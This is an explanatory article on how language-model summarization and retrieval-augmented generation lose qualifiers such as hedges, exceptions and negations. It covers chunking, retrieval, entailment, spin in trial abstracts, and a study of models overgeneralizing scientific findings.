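# How summarization and retrieval remove hedges, caveats and negations from sources

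## The words that limit a claim, and how a source becomes an answer

A language model that summarizes a document, or answers a question from a collection of documents, has to leave out most of the original wording. It sometimes leaves out qualifiers, the words or passages that limit a claim. A qualifier may mark the claim as uncertain, restrict it to certain people or conditions, name an exception, attribute it to someone, or deny it. If the model keeps a claim but drops its qualifier, the reader gets a broader or firmer claim than the author made.

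Here is a short passage about an invented drug:

> Nelotrine may lower the risk of stroke in adults over 65 with atrial fibrillation, except in those with severe kidney disease. According to the manufacturer, patients tolerate the tablets well. The trial found no evidence that nelotrine prevents heart attacks.

And here is a careless one-line summary of it:

> Nelotrine prevents strokes and heart attacks, and patients tolerate it well.

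The summary keeps the passage's topics but drops all its limits. It omits "may", the age group and the heart condition, and patients with severe kidney disease now seem to benefit too. It presents the manufacturer's opinion of its own tablets as fact, and it reverses the finding about heart attacks by dropping "no evidence that". Many omissions are harmless, but a reader who has only the summary cannot tell whether anything important is missing.

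### Kinds of qualifier

A hedge is wording that marks a claim as less than certain, like "may" in the passage. Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008), in *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, trace the term to the linguist Lakoff, who proposed that sentences can be true to some extent instead of simply true or false. Most hedges are single words: modal verbs ("may", "could"), verbs of judgment ("suggest", "believe"), verbs of appearance ("seem", "appear"), and adjectives, adverbs and nouns such as "likely", "perhaps" and "possibility". Other hedges have no single cue word, such as statements that point to the limits of an experiment or admit ignorance ("relatively little is known about"). Cue words also don't always signal a hedge. In a sentence about gaps that "appeared" in an insect's eye, the verb means only that the gaps came into view.

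Hedges differ in strength, and in medicine the difference can affect a patient's treatment. A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but start treating "pneumonia" at once. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorts the wording of clinical records into five levels, from certain absence to conditions that the doctor only intends to check. In between, "likely" and "suspicious for" mark a condition as probable, "may" and "cannot exclude" as possible, and "equivocal" as undetermined. Small changes of form also matter. "Pneumonia ruled out" means the patient does not have pneumonia, while "rule out pneumonia" means nobody knows yet.

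Negation uses words such as "not", "without" or "no evidence of" to say that something is absent or did not happen. Du and colleagues place "no evidence of" among the expressions for certain absence, which suits a radiologist's report on a scan. In the nelotrine trial the same words are weaker, because a small trial can miss an effect that exists. A negative word can also serve as a hedge. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of enlarged lymph nodes that a radiologist "cannot" completely exclude, which means that they may be present. Another of its examples, "no primary impairment" of a patient's hormone metabolism, could mean either that there is no impairment or that there is one but it is not primary.

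A scope restriction tells the reader for whom, when, at what dose or in which sample a result holds. In the passage it is "in adults over 65 with atrial fibrillation". *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (Hsia, Lipton and Singh, 2026) points out that outside medicine the restriction is often a time period, a software version, a role or a legal jurisdiction. Its example is the musical *Wicked*. Kristin Chenoweth played a part in the original Broadway production, and Ariana Grande played the same part in the film, so the correct answer to a question about who played it depends on whether the question includes the words "on Broadway".

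An exception removes cases that the claim would otherwise cover, usually with "except", "unless" or "apart from". Losing an exception can be worse than losing a scope restriction. Dropping "in adults over 65" from the nelotrine claim extends it to younger people, whom the passage doesn't discuss, while dropping the exception extends it to kidney patients, whom the author specifically excluded.

Attribution identifies whose claim it is. An author who writes "according to the manufacturer" reports the claim without necessarily endorsing it, and "previous studies have shown" means that the evidence comes from outside the present study.

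A caveat is a separate statement of a limitation, condition or exception. The nelotrine report might contain one several pages after its main result: "Follow-up ended after twelve weeks, and a third of the participants had stopped taking the tablets." This sentence doesn't mention strokes or name the drug, so a reader has to work out that it weakens the claim about strokes.

These kinds of limiting words can all attach to the same core claim, so a summary can lose them and still look accurate. *Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation* (Thompson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2011) takes one sentence from molecular biology, in which a gene's product activates a group of other genes, and varies the words around it. In these versions, the activation is "known", the researchers "examined whether" it happens, it did "not" happen, it "might" happen, it happened "partially", or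 "previous studies" showed it. A program that recorded only the type of event and the molecules involved would store the same entry for all six.

### Where qualifiers sit

Hedges and negations nearly always share a sentence with the claim they limit. Vincze and colleagues marked the words that each hedge or negation applies to in medical and biological texts. A verb such as "may" or "suggest" usually applies to what follows it, up to the end of the clause, while "without" applies to the phrase after it. Some hedges come after the claim, as when a radiologist describes a finding and ends with "is, however, possible". Between 13 and 19 percent of the sentences in their three collections contained a hedge, and about 13 percent contained a negation.

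An attribution often applies to later sentences as well as its own. Suppose the nelotrine passage continued: "According to the manufacturer, patients tolerate the tablets well. Side effects are mild and pass within a week." The second sentence is still the manufacturer's claim, but nothing in it shows this. The same is true of scope restrictions in long documents. An author may define the study group once and write "patients" from then on, expecting the reader to remember which patients are meant.

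In a clinical trial report, a claim and the words that limit it can be many pages apart. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, has a 30-item checklist that puts the rules on who could take part in the Methods, as item 12a, and the trial's limitations, including how far its results generalise, at the end of the Discussion, as item 30. Authors need not follow that order, but they tend to stay close to it. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) examined 300 biomedical papers and found that 73 percent acknowledged a limitation in the discussion section, but only 5 percent in the abstract. A system that reads only abstracts will therefore see few caveats of this kind.

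Even a system with the full article has to recognise the caveats in it. Some authors put them under a heading that contains the word "limitations". Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic categorization of self-acknowledged limitations in randomized controlled trial publications*, also looked under headings that contained "weakness", "caveat", "shortcoming" or "drawback", and found about five limitation sentences per trial report. Other authors use no heading. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles* lists ten forms of limitation statement, including reasons for reading the results cautiously that never use the word "limitation". Caveats can also appear in footnotes. A table may give a success rate, for example, with a note beneath it that the rate excludes everyone who dropped out.

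### Two routes from source to reader

In direct summarization, software places the whole text in the prompt, so every qualifier reaches the model that writes the summary. The same method works for answering questions about a small collection of documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering guide, recommends it for collections under 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 500 pages.

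Larger collections need retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Course slides from Stanford University (2026) reduce RAG to retrieving documents from a collection and then having a language model write an answer from them. In practice there are more than these two steps, and some happen before anyone asks a question.

Software first divides each document into chunks, typically of a few hundred tokens. The default in OpenAI's file-search tool is 800 tokens, about two pages by Anthropic's rule of thumb, and each chunk shares 400 tokens with its neighbour so that a passage at the edge of one chunk falls inside another. An embedding model then represents each chunk's text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is stored in a database. OpenAI's default is 256 numbers. Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar content similar lists, so software can treat each list as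 a position in space and find related texts by looking for nearby positions.

When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and compares it with the stored chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths together. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

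Many systems also run a keyword search, most often with a formula called BM25. It adds up a score for each word of the question that occurs in a chunk. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long chunk scores lower than a short one with the same number of matches. Anthropic gives the example of a customer who types the error code "TS-999". An embedding search may return general material on error codes, while BM25 finds that exact string. But BM25 misses paraphrases, so a chunk about "cerebral infarction" scores nothing for the word "stroke". *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes combining the two searches as a robust default because they fail in different cases.

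Reranking is a second, slower pass over the results. The embedding model processed the question and the chunks separately, so their wording has not yet been compared directly. A reranker processes the question together with each candidate chunk and gives the pair a new score. This would take too long for a whole collection, so the system reranks only a shortlist. In Anthropic's set-up, the reranker cut 150 chunks to 20, which went into the prompt for the model to use in writing its answer.

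Some newer systems use agentic RAG, which Tang and colleagues define as letting the model decide what to search for, how often to search and when to stop.

### Where a qualifier can drop out

A qualifier can disappear at five points along this path: cutting, matching, selecting, writing, and summarizing again. The first three occur only in RAG. If a qualifier is lost at one of those three, the model that writes the answer never receives it, so telling that model to preserve caveats cannot by itself restore the qualifier.

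Splitting a source into chunks can separate a claim from its caveat. The software splits the text before anyone asks a question, so the cuts can't be based on which sentences a reader will need together. A cut at a fixed length can also fall mid-sentence and separate "Nelotrine may lower the risk of stroke" from "except in those with severe kidney disease".

Matching favours text that resembles the question, and a caveat may not resemble it. Suppose the question is "Does nelotrine prevent strokes?" and a chunk holds only the caveat about twelve weeks of follow-up and people who stopped taking their tablets. The question and the chunk share no words, so the chunk's BM25 score is zero. An embedding search might still connect them, but chunks that mention nelotrine and strokes by name may rank higher.

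If a system passes on only the top 20 chunks, a caveat in the 21st does not reach the model. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a legal collection, where the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison term. The search found both terms, but the reranker scored one below the threshold, and the model replied that this term was missing from its documents. The gap was visible in that answer, but when the missing chunk holds a caveat, the answer can look complete. Some systems also remove sentences from the selected chunks, and an agent may stop searching as soon as it has found the claim.

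At the writing stage, the model can reproduce a claim without its qualifier even though both are in its prompt. This affects direct summarization as much as RAG. The model may also overlook a qualifier in the question. In the *Wicked* illustration, the retrieved pages mention Grande more often than Chenoweth, and the model names Grande although the question specifies Broadway. The model can also add a negation that the source doesn't contain. In an example from Leung and colleagues, the retrieved text contained nothing about a company's fundraising in a certain month, and the model answered that the company had raised no money.

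Repeated summarization is more common than the simple picture of RAG suggests. The system in *RECON* (2025) condenses retrieved passages before the answering model receives them, and its summarizer sometimes lost details, including the dates and quantities that usually restrict a claim's scope. Other systems group chunks, summarize each group, then summarize the summaries, so a search may return text two or three steps removed from the original. In long agent sessions, software also frees space by replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. People add further rounds when they paste an answer into a memo and ask for a shorter version. If one of these summaries drops the exception for kidney patients, no later step can restore it without going back to the trial report.

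## When leaving out a qualifier misstates the source

Every summary leaves something out, so omission alone isn't an error. One way to find harmful omissions is to check whether the source entails the shortened sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true whenever the source is. If it does, the reader loses detail but doesn't gain a false belief from the sentence itself; otherwise, the summary contains a claim that isn't in the source.

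"Nelotrine may lower the risk of stroke" does not entail "Nelotrine lowers the risk of stroke", because the first can be true even if the drug turns out to do nothing. The effect of deleting a scope restriction is harder to predict, since deleting the same two words can misstate the source in one sentence but not in another.

### Why deleting a restriction strengthens some claims and weakens others

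Suppose a trial report contains the sentence "All treated adults over 60 improved." A summary that drops "over 60" also covers younger adults, so it would be false if even one treated younger adult didn't improve. If the sentence were "Some adults over 60 improved", the shortened version would still be true, since anyone over 60 who improved is also an adult who improved. The deletion enlarges the group in both cases, which makes an "all" claim stronger, because more people have to fit it, and a "some" claim weaker, because one example from anywhere in the larger group is enough.

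Linguists call this property of words monotonicity. *HELP* (2019), a set of test sentences for language software, uses "some" as its example of a word that allows broadening throughout its sentence. For example, if some boys are happily dancing, then some people are dancing. Other words allow broadening in only one part of the sentence, or in none. The table below applies the classification in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) to sentences of the form "All adults over 60 improved within a month".

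| First word of the claim | Deleting "over 60" | Deleting "within a month" |
|---|---|---|
| some, several, a few | safe | safe |
| all, every, each | unsafe | safe |
| most | unsafe | safe |
| no, few, at most ten | unsafe | unsafe |

The last row matters most for reports of harm. "No adults over 60 relapsed within a month" could be true even if many relapsed in the second month, but without "within a month" the sentence says that none relapsed at all. If most adults over 60 improved, or a given percentage of them did, the share among all adults could be higher or lower, so the sentence supports no conclusion about the wider group.

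Software can apply these rules. *NeuralLog* (2021), a program that checks entailment, deletes a modifier only where the broader statement still follows, and inserts one only where the narrower statement does. Neural language models of that period were less reliable. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) cites studies in which models trained on standard entailment data treated nearly every sentence like one with "some", where deleting a modifier is safe. An automatic checker built on such a model would have accepted "All treated adults improved" as a fair summary.

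### Hedges, attributions, negations and exceptions

A hedge, an attribution or a negation usually applies to a whole claim. It can be left out without misstating the source only if the claim with those words entails the claim without them. "Researchers have proved that nelotrine prevents strokes" entails "Nelotrine prevents strokes". Adding "possibly" or "according to the manufacturer" to the claim doesn't entail it, because something possible may not be true and the manufacturer may be wrong. Deleting "not" leaves a sentence that contradicts the source.

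A summary can keep a negation and still misstate the source. "The trial found no evidence that nelotrine prevents heart attacks" might become "Nelotrine does not prevent heart attacks", which is a stronger claim than a small trial can support. Similarly, "Not all patients improved" might be shortened to "Patients did not improve", which seems to deny that anyone got better.

Removing an exception can make a summary contradict its source. Readers normally take "every patient except those with kidney disease benefited" to mean that the kidney patients did not benefit, whereas "every patient benefited" means that they did. *Generalized Quantifiers*, a work on the logic of quantity expressions, lists "every ... except Mary" and "no ... but John" alongside "all", "most" and "at least five" as expressions of a single type. On that view, the exception is part of the quantity expression, so removing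 it changes the quantity stated.

Omitting a qualifier is harmful when the resulting sentence goes beyond the source and the difference would change what a reader believes or does. Shortening "about 12 percent" to "12 percent" fails the test, because the first does not entail the second, but few readers would act differently on the two.

### Generics

The test needs two sentences with clear meanings, and a generic often lacks one. A generic is a statement about a whole category that doesn't give a quantity, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives examples that no fixed quantity fits. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed" although more than nine in ten are. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false even though "books are usually paperbacks"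 is true.

Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, divides the many theories of generics into two families. Inductivists hold that a generic is true if sufficiently many members of the category have the property, but they struggle to define "sufficiently many". The rival view is that a generic states a rule, biological, social or otherwise, and that individual cases don't settle whether the rule holds. This view handles the odd examples better but leaves it unclear how anyone learns that a rule is in force. Cohen reports no agreement on which is right.

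Whether "70 percent of the treated patients improved" entails the generic "treated patients improve" depends on what generics mean. An inductivist might accept 70 percent as enough. Someone who takes generics to state rules would want to know whether the trial had found a regularity or an accident of its sample. The cautious course for a summarizer is to use a generic only where the source does, because readers may take it to cover far more people than the trial did. Experiments have since measured this risk.

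### True sentences that mislead

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it follows from the source. Suppose that in a second trial, nelotrine lowered the rate of stroke by a fifth but doubled the rate of serious bleeding. A summary that gave only the stroke result would be true, but a patient who read nothing else might take a drug that they would otherwise refuse.

American securities law addresses the same problem. One rule forbids companies to omit an important fact if the omission makes their statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that this rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifying information. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. The Court's example of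 a half-truth, as reported by the legal publisher CCH (2024), is a seller who reveals that two new roads may run near a property but doesn't mention a third that might cut through it.

An editor can check a summary in the same order, taking each statement and looking in the source for facts that would change how a reader understands it. The legal boundary is too lenient for summaries, though, because leaving a subject out altogether can mislead as much as half-reporting it. Anyone who reads a summary of a drug trial expects it to mention a serious harm, so silence about safety implies that the trial found none.

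Omissions of this kind are hard to spot from the summary alone because the topic stays the same. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compared misleading news headlines with the full stories and found that their framing still overlapped substantially, with a ratio of about 0.56. The headlines mostly distorted what the story implied. *RCMN* (2026) tested how well models understand misleading public messages given only the claim and some context. The models could often work out how readers would take a message and what its sender intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when it misled by omission. A checker therefore needs the source as well as the summary.

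### Added hedges

The entailment test does not detect added hedges. If nelotrine lowers the risk of stroke, then it is also logically true that it may, so a summarizer could add "may" to every sentence and pass. But readers take "may" as a sign that the author was unsure, and here the author wasn't. Adding "possible" before "pneumonia" can delay treatment, and rewriting a firm warning against giving a drug to kidney patients as "may not suit some patients" weakens it.

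Models sometimes make a source sound less certain than it is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports or simplify them for patients, and used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. Llama 3.3 70B weakened the certainty of about 20 percent of the sentences and strengthened fewer. The other four models weakened between 5 and 10 percent and strengthened more than they weakened. With sentences about scientific findings, most of the models weakened between a fifth and a half of those that were originally highly certain. Part of that is unavoidable, since a sentence that is already highly certain can hardly become more so. Belem and colleagues warn that weakening certainty can obscure well-supported conclusions.

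A checker has to look for added hedges as well as missing ones. A summary can leave out details, but it should state each claim it keeps with the same certainty as the source.

### Fidelity to the text

People judge summaries by three standards: fidelity to the source, fidelity to the evidence, and usefulness to the reader. The discussion so far has used only the first.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, argue that a summary should be faithful to its source. They compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the originals and deliberately did not assess whether the scientists' own conclusions were justified. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary wants the text's claims, so any change in how broadly a claim applies is a fault. The scientists may have avoided a broader claim because their data did not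 support it. This standard is also the easiest to apply, since anyone who has both texts can compare them without being an expert on the subject.

Peters and Chin-Yee concede that broad statements are not always wrong. Scientists learn by generalizing from samples, and people reasonably want to know what a result means for them now, not just what happened to the trial participants.

### Fidelity to the evidence, and the problem of spin

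Authors can misjudge their own results. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that researchers generalize from their samples automatically, often without noticing and without enough evidence. A summary that is faithful to such an author repeats the mistake. Fidelity to the evidence is a stricter standard, under which the summary should match what the study found even where the author's wording does not. This standard clearly appeals to a patient, who wants to know about the drug and has no particular interest in how its developers described it.

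These two standards differ most clearly in cases of spin, which is reporting that presents a trial more favourably than its results warrant. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three main types: misleading reporting of results, such as omitting a disappointing outcome; conclusions that the data don't support, such as a causal claim; and the extension of results to people the trial did not study.

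One example is the abstract of a cancer trial that compared treatment A with comparator B. The primary outcome, the main result the trial was designed to measure, was the time until the disease progressed. The hazard ratio was 0.92, meaning that the disease progressed at 92 percent of the rate seen with comparator B. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data were reasonably compatible with anything from a 26 percent lower rate of progression to a 14 percent higher one. The abstract's conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B, with results "slightly favoring" it. In a version rewritten to remove the spin, the conclusion is that treatment A was not more effective, and the results include the death rates missing from the original, 35.4 percent with treatment A and 33.5 percent with comparator B.

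Summarizing the first version as "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B" would be faithful to the text and pass the entailment test, but it would still mislead a patient choosing between A and B.

Ajdovec and colleagues cite audits that found spin in 47 to 71 percent of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 93 trials whose primary outcomes were not statistically significant and found spin in 57 percent of abstracts and 67 percent of main texts. Giving a model the whole article therefore doesn't remove the problem, although a main text also has more sections in which spin can occur. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found a lower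 rate, with spin in 25 of 71 trials. The most common form was optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

Developers often use abstracts to train and test summarizers, treating each one as the correct summary of its article. *Less is More* (2026) questions this practice, because abstracts can omit harms, give numbers that differ from the article's, and draw conclusions stronger than the evidence supports. A summarizer that scores well when compared with these abstracts may have learned to make the same errors.

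### How spin affects language models

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on 30 pairs of abstracts, including the treatment A pair above. The pairs came from an earlier experiment with clinicians and cancer researchers, so the models' answers could be compared with theirs. Each pair described one cancer trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome, once with spin and once without. The two versions differed in length by at most 25 words, and neutral labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drug names.

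In the first task, the prompt explained spin and asked whether an abstract contained it. The models were right 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 percent, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract.

In the second task, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, they rated the version with spin 3.38 points higher. The human experts had raised their scores by only 0.71 points, and had also rated the trials with spin as slightly less rigorous and less important. All 22 models were more swayed than the experts. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had recognized nearly all the spin, rated benefit 2.5 points higher when spin was present. The average gap fell to 1.14 points when the prompt told models to look for spin before rating the treatment, so models that could recognize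 spin when asked had not adequately allowed for it unprompted.

For the third task, each model explained the abstracts in language suitable for a ten-year-old. Three of the models then rated the treatments from these explanations alone, and scored them 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. One pair of abstracts described a childhood leukaemia trial. From the version with spin, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that survival was about the same in both groups but that girls did better on the treatment. From the neutral version, it wrote that treatment A was no better than the regular medicine.

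The third result shows that other models could still detect the spin, but no lay readers took part, so it is less certain how patients would have understood the explanations. The sample was also small and covered only cancer. Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The gap in rated benefit shrank to 1.99 points, perhaps because a model had done the rewriting. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

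### Usefulness to the reader

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a response to Peters and Chin-Yee, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. He argues that abstracts are deliberately short and cautious, whereas discussion sections interpret the findings and often generalize well beyond them. Readers expect some of that interpretation in a summary, so a method that counts every step beyond the abstract's wording as an error will also count normal scientific reasoning as an error. In his view, the study measured how closely models follow a text but didn't establish whether they distort the evidence.

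He is right that broader wording is not automatically false. A summary that preserved every restriction could be useless to a reader who wanted to know whether a finding mattered. But his view that the abstract is the cautious part of an article is harder to accept for trials with disappointing results, because so many of their abstracts contain spin. Usefulness also depends on the reader, and a model may have little information about who that is. A student may want the general idea, while a doctor about to prescribe the drug needs to know which patients to exclude.

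Interpretation is also most useful when readers can tell it apart from reporting. If a summary broadens a claim without marking the change, readers will attribute the broader claim to the study. Attribution can often prevent this, and it can reconcile the three standards while adding few words. A summary of the treatment A trial might read: "The paper concludes that treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B, but the trial found no significant difference in how soon the disease progressed, and treatment A could be somewhat worse."

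## Findings stated more broadly than the study supports

Peters and Chin-Yee counted how often summaries by ten language models made broader claims than their sources. The rate reached 73 percent for one model, but it depends heavily on which wording changes the researchers counted as broader.

### How the study worked

The researchers collected 200 abstracts, taking the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight journals at the end of 2023. Half came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals that cover several sciences, such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts and another 600 summaries of 100 full-length reports of clinical studies. A medical expert had already summarized each of those reports for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, so the researchers could compare the models' summaries with human ones.

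Four of the models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The newer models summarized only the 100 medical abstracts among the 200.

Two coders then read the claims about results in every text and looked for three features:

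- **Generics.** The claim is a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", and not a statement about, say, 75 percent of the participants.
- **Present tense.** The claim presents the result as true now. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release about the study, gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" and becomes one that "is effective".
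- **Recommendations.** The claim tells people what to do. "Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from this therapy" describes a result, while "doctors should recommend this therapy" guides action.

The coders called a text's conclusions "generalized" if they found at least one of these features and "restricted" if they found none. A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of the texts as a check. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The coders therefore applied the rules consistently, but this does not establish that the rules pick out errors.

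### The dulaglutide summary

One of the medical abstracts reported a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or insulin. It concluded that 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week for 26 weeks controlled blood sugar better than a placebo did. The drug had no effect on the participants' body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

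The model kept the age group and the disease but omitted the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26-week treatment period, so its claim had no time limit. It also omitted the result for BMI, which would matter to a patient who hoped to lose weight. Nothing in the abstract's concluding sentence corresponds to the word "safe", and a treatment can control blood sugar better than placebo without being safe.

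Dropping the phrase about metformin and insulin mattered less. The trial included patients who took these drugs and patients who didn't, so readers mostly lost the information that the result was not limited to one of those groups.

A faithful summary can be only seven words longer than the model's sentence: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not change their BMI." It leaves out the exact doses, which a prescribing doctor would still have to look up.

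### Two ways of counting

Peters and Chin-Yee count overgeneralizations in two ways. Their overall count is the number of summaries with generalized conclusions minus the number of originals with them. Their specific count is the number of summaries with generalized conclusions whose own sources had restricted ones.

ChatGPT-4o shows how the two fit together. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had generalized conclusions. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had them:

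overall count = 65 − 20 = 45

The specific count was 48, the number of restricted abstracts the model broadened. The overall count was 45 because it subtracted the three generalized abstracts the model narrowed, so each summary that was too narrow canceled out one that was too broad.

Total counts can hide changes to individual abstracts, because broadened and narrowed conclusions cancel out. Claude 2 produced almost exactly as many generalized conclusions as the 200 abstracts contained, but it had broadened 10 abstracts and narrowed 13. The rate of broadening also depends on which abstracts are counted. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical abstracts, but only 80 had restricted conclusions, so it broadened 60 percent of the ones it could have.

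### Results for the newer models

The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

| Model | Generalized summaries | Broadened | Narrowed | Overall count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 | 69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 | 20 |
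| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 | 11 |

The study's best-known result is that LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. This range covers several prompts, as DeepSeek's 26 percent came from the simple request and LLaMA's 73 percent came from a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries were less likely to have generalized conclusions when temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was at its lowest.

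Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models differed significantly from the original abstracts. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, but this doesn't show that Claude models don't overgeneralize. Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of generalized conclusions from 20 to 40, one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which is among the six. Their p-values, 0.064 for Claude and 0.047 for ChatGPT, fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Neither model meets the stricter cut-off of 0.025 that the study had set to allow for multiple tests. The Claude models did broaden far fewer abstracts than LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o.

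Newer models also tended to generalize more often than older ones. On the medical abstracts, the number of generalized summaries rose from 51 with LLaMA 2 to 89 with LLaMA 3.3, and from 19 with Claude 2 to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's models were an exception, rising from 50 with GPT-4 Turbo to 65 with ChatGPT-4o, then falling to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training models to seem helpful may favour confident, widely applicable answers.

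### The comparison with expert summaries

For the full-length articles, the expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized, while the models' summaries did. Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 4.85 for the models against the experts (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Both the paper and the press release describe the models as nearly five times as likely to generalize, which is easy to misread because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

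Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. With 20 generalized conclusions in 100 abstracts, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. LLaMA 3.3's 89 generalized summaries give odds of 89 to 11, or about 8.1. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 32. The odds ratio from the study's statistical model, which adjusts for conditions such as the prompt, is 39. Generalized conclusions were about four and a half times as common in LLaMA's summaries as in the abstracts, not 39 times as common.

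The practical meaning of an odds ratio of 4.85 depends on how many of the expert summaries had generalized conclusions. If 5 percent did, the models' share would be about 20 percent, or four times as high. If the experts' share were 40 percent, the models' would be about 76 percent, less than twice as high. The ratio does not show how far a summary went beyond its source or whether the broader claim was false.

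The figure also averages results from very different models. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Two thirds of the 600 summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo. None came from Claude, so the comparison doesn't show how Claude models would have done against the experts.

### Does the coding detect errors?

Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already had generalized conclusions by the study's own rules. These were 20 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from other journals. The older models therefore had only 12 restricted abstracts to broaden in the non-medical half of the sample. If a model broadened an already generalized conclusion further, the count did not change.

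The gap between 20 and 88 also weakens Grawitch's objection that abstracts are an unusually cautious standard, because most of the non-medical abstracts were not cautious in this sense. But the gap may be due as much to house style as to caution, since leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense. A model that writes in the ordinary present tense will depart from that style whether or not it exaggerates the finding.

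Whether a summary counted as broader than its source seems to have depended almost entirely on tense. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee list each kind of change separately for eight combinations of model and prompt, and in all eight the number of broadened summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions, since a generic is a present-tense statement. Recommendations contributed little. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo turned a description into a recommendation 5 times in 200, compared with 41 shifts of tense and 51 shifts to a generic.

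Some of these changes would hardly affect a reader. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers and cancer deaths than no surgery in adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" but kept the patient group, the comparison and both outcomes. Another abstract concluded that a procedure to restore blood flow in patients with severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "safe and effective", with significant benefits for saving limbs. Each summary counts as one overgeneralization, although only the second changed the substance of the finding.

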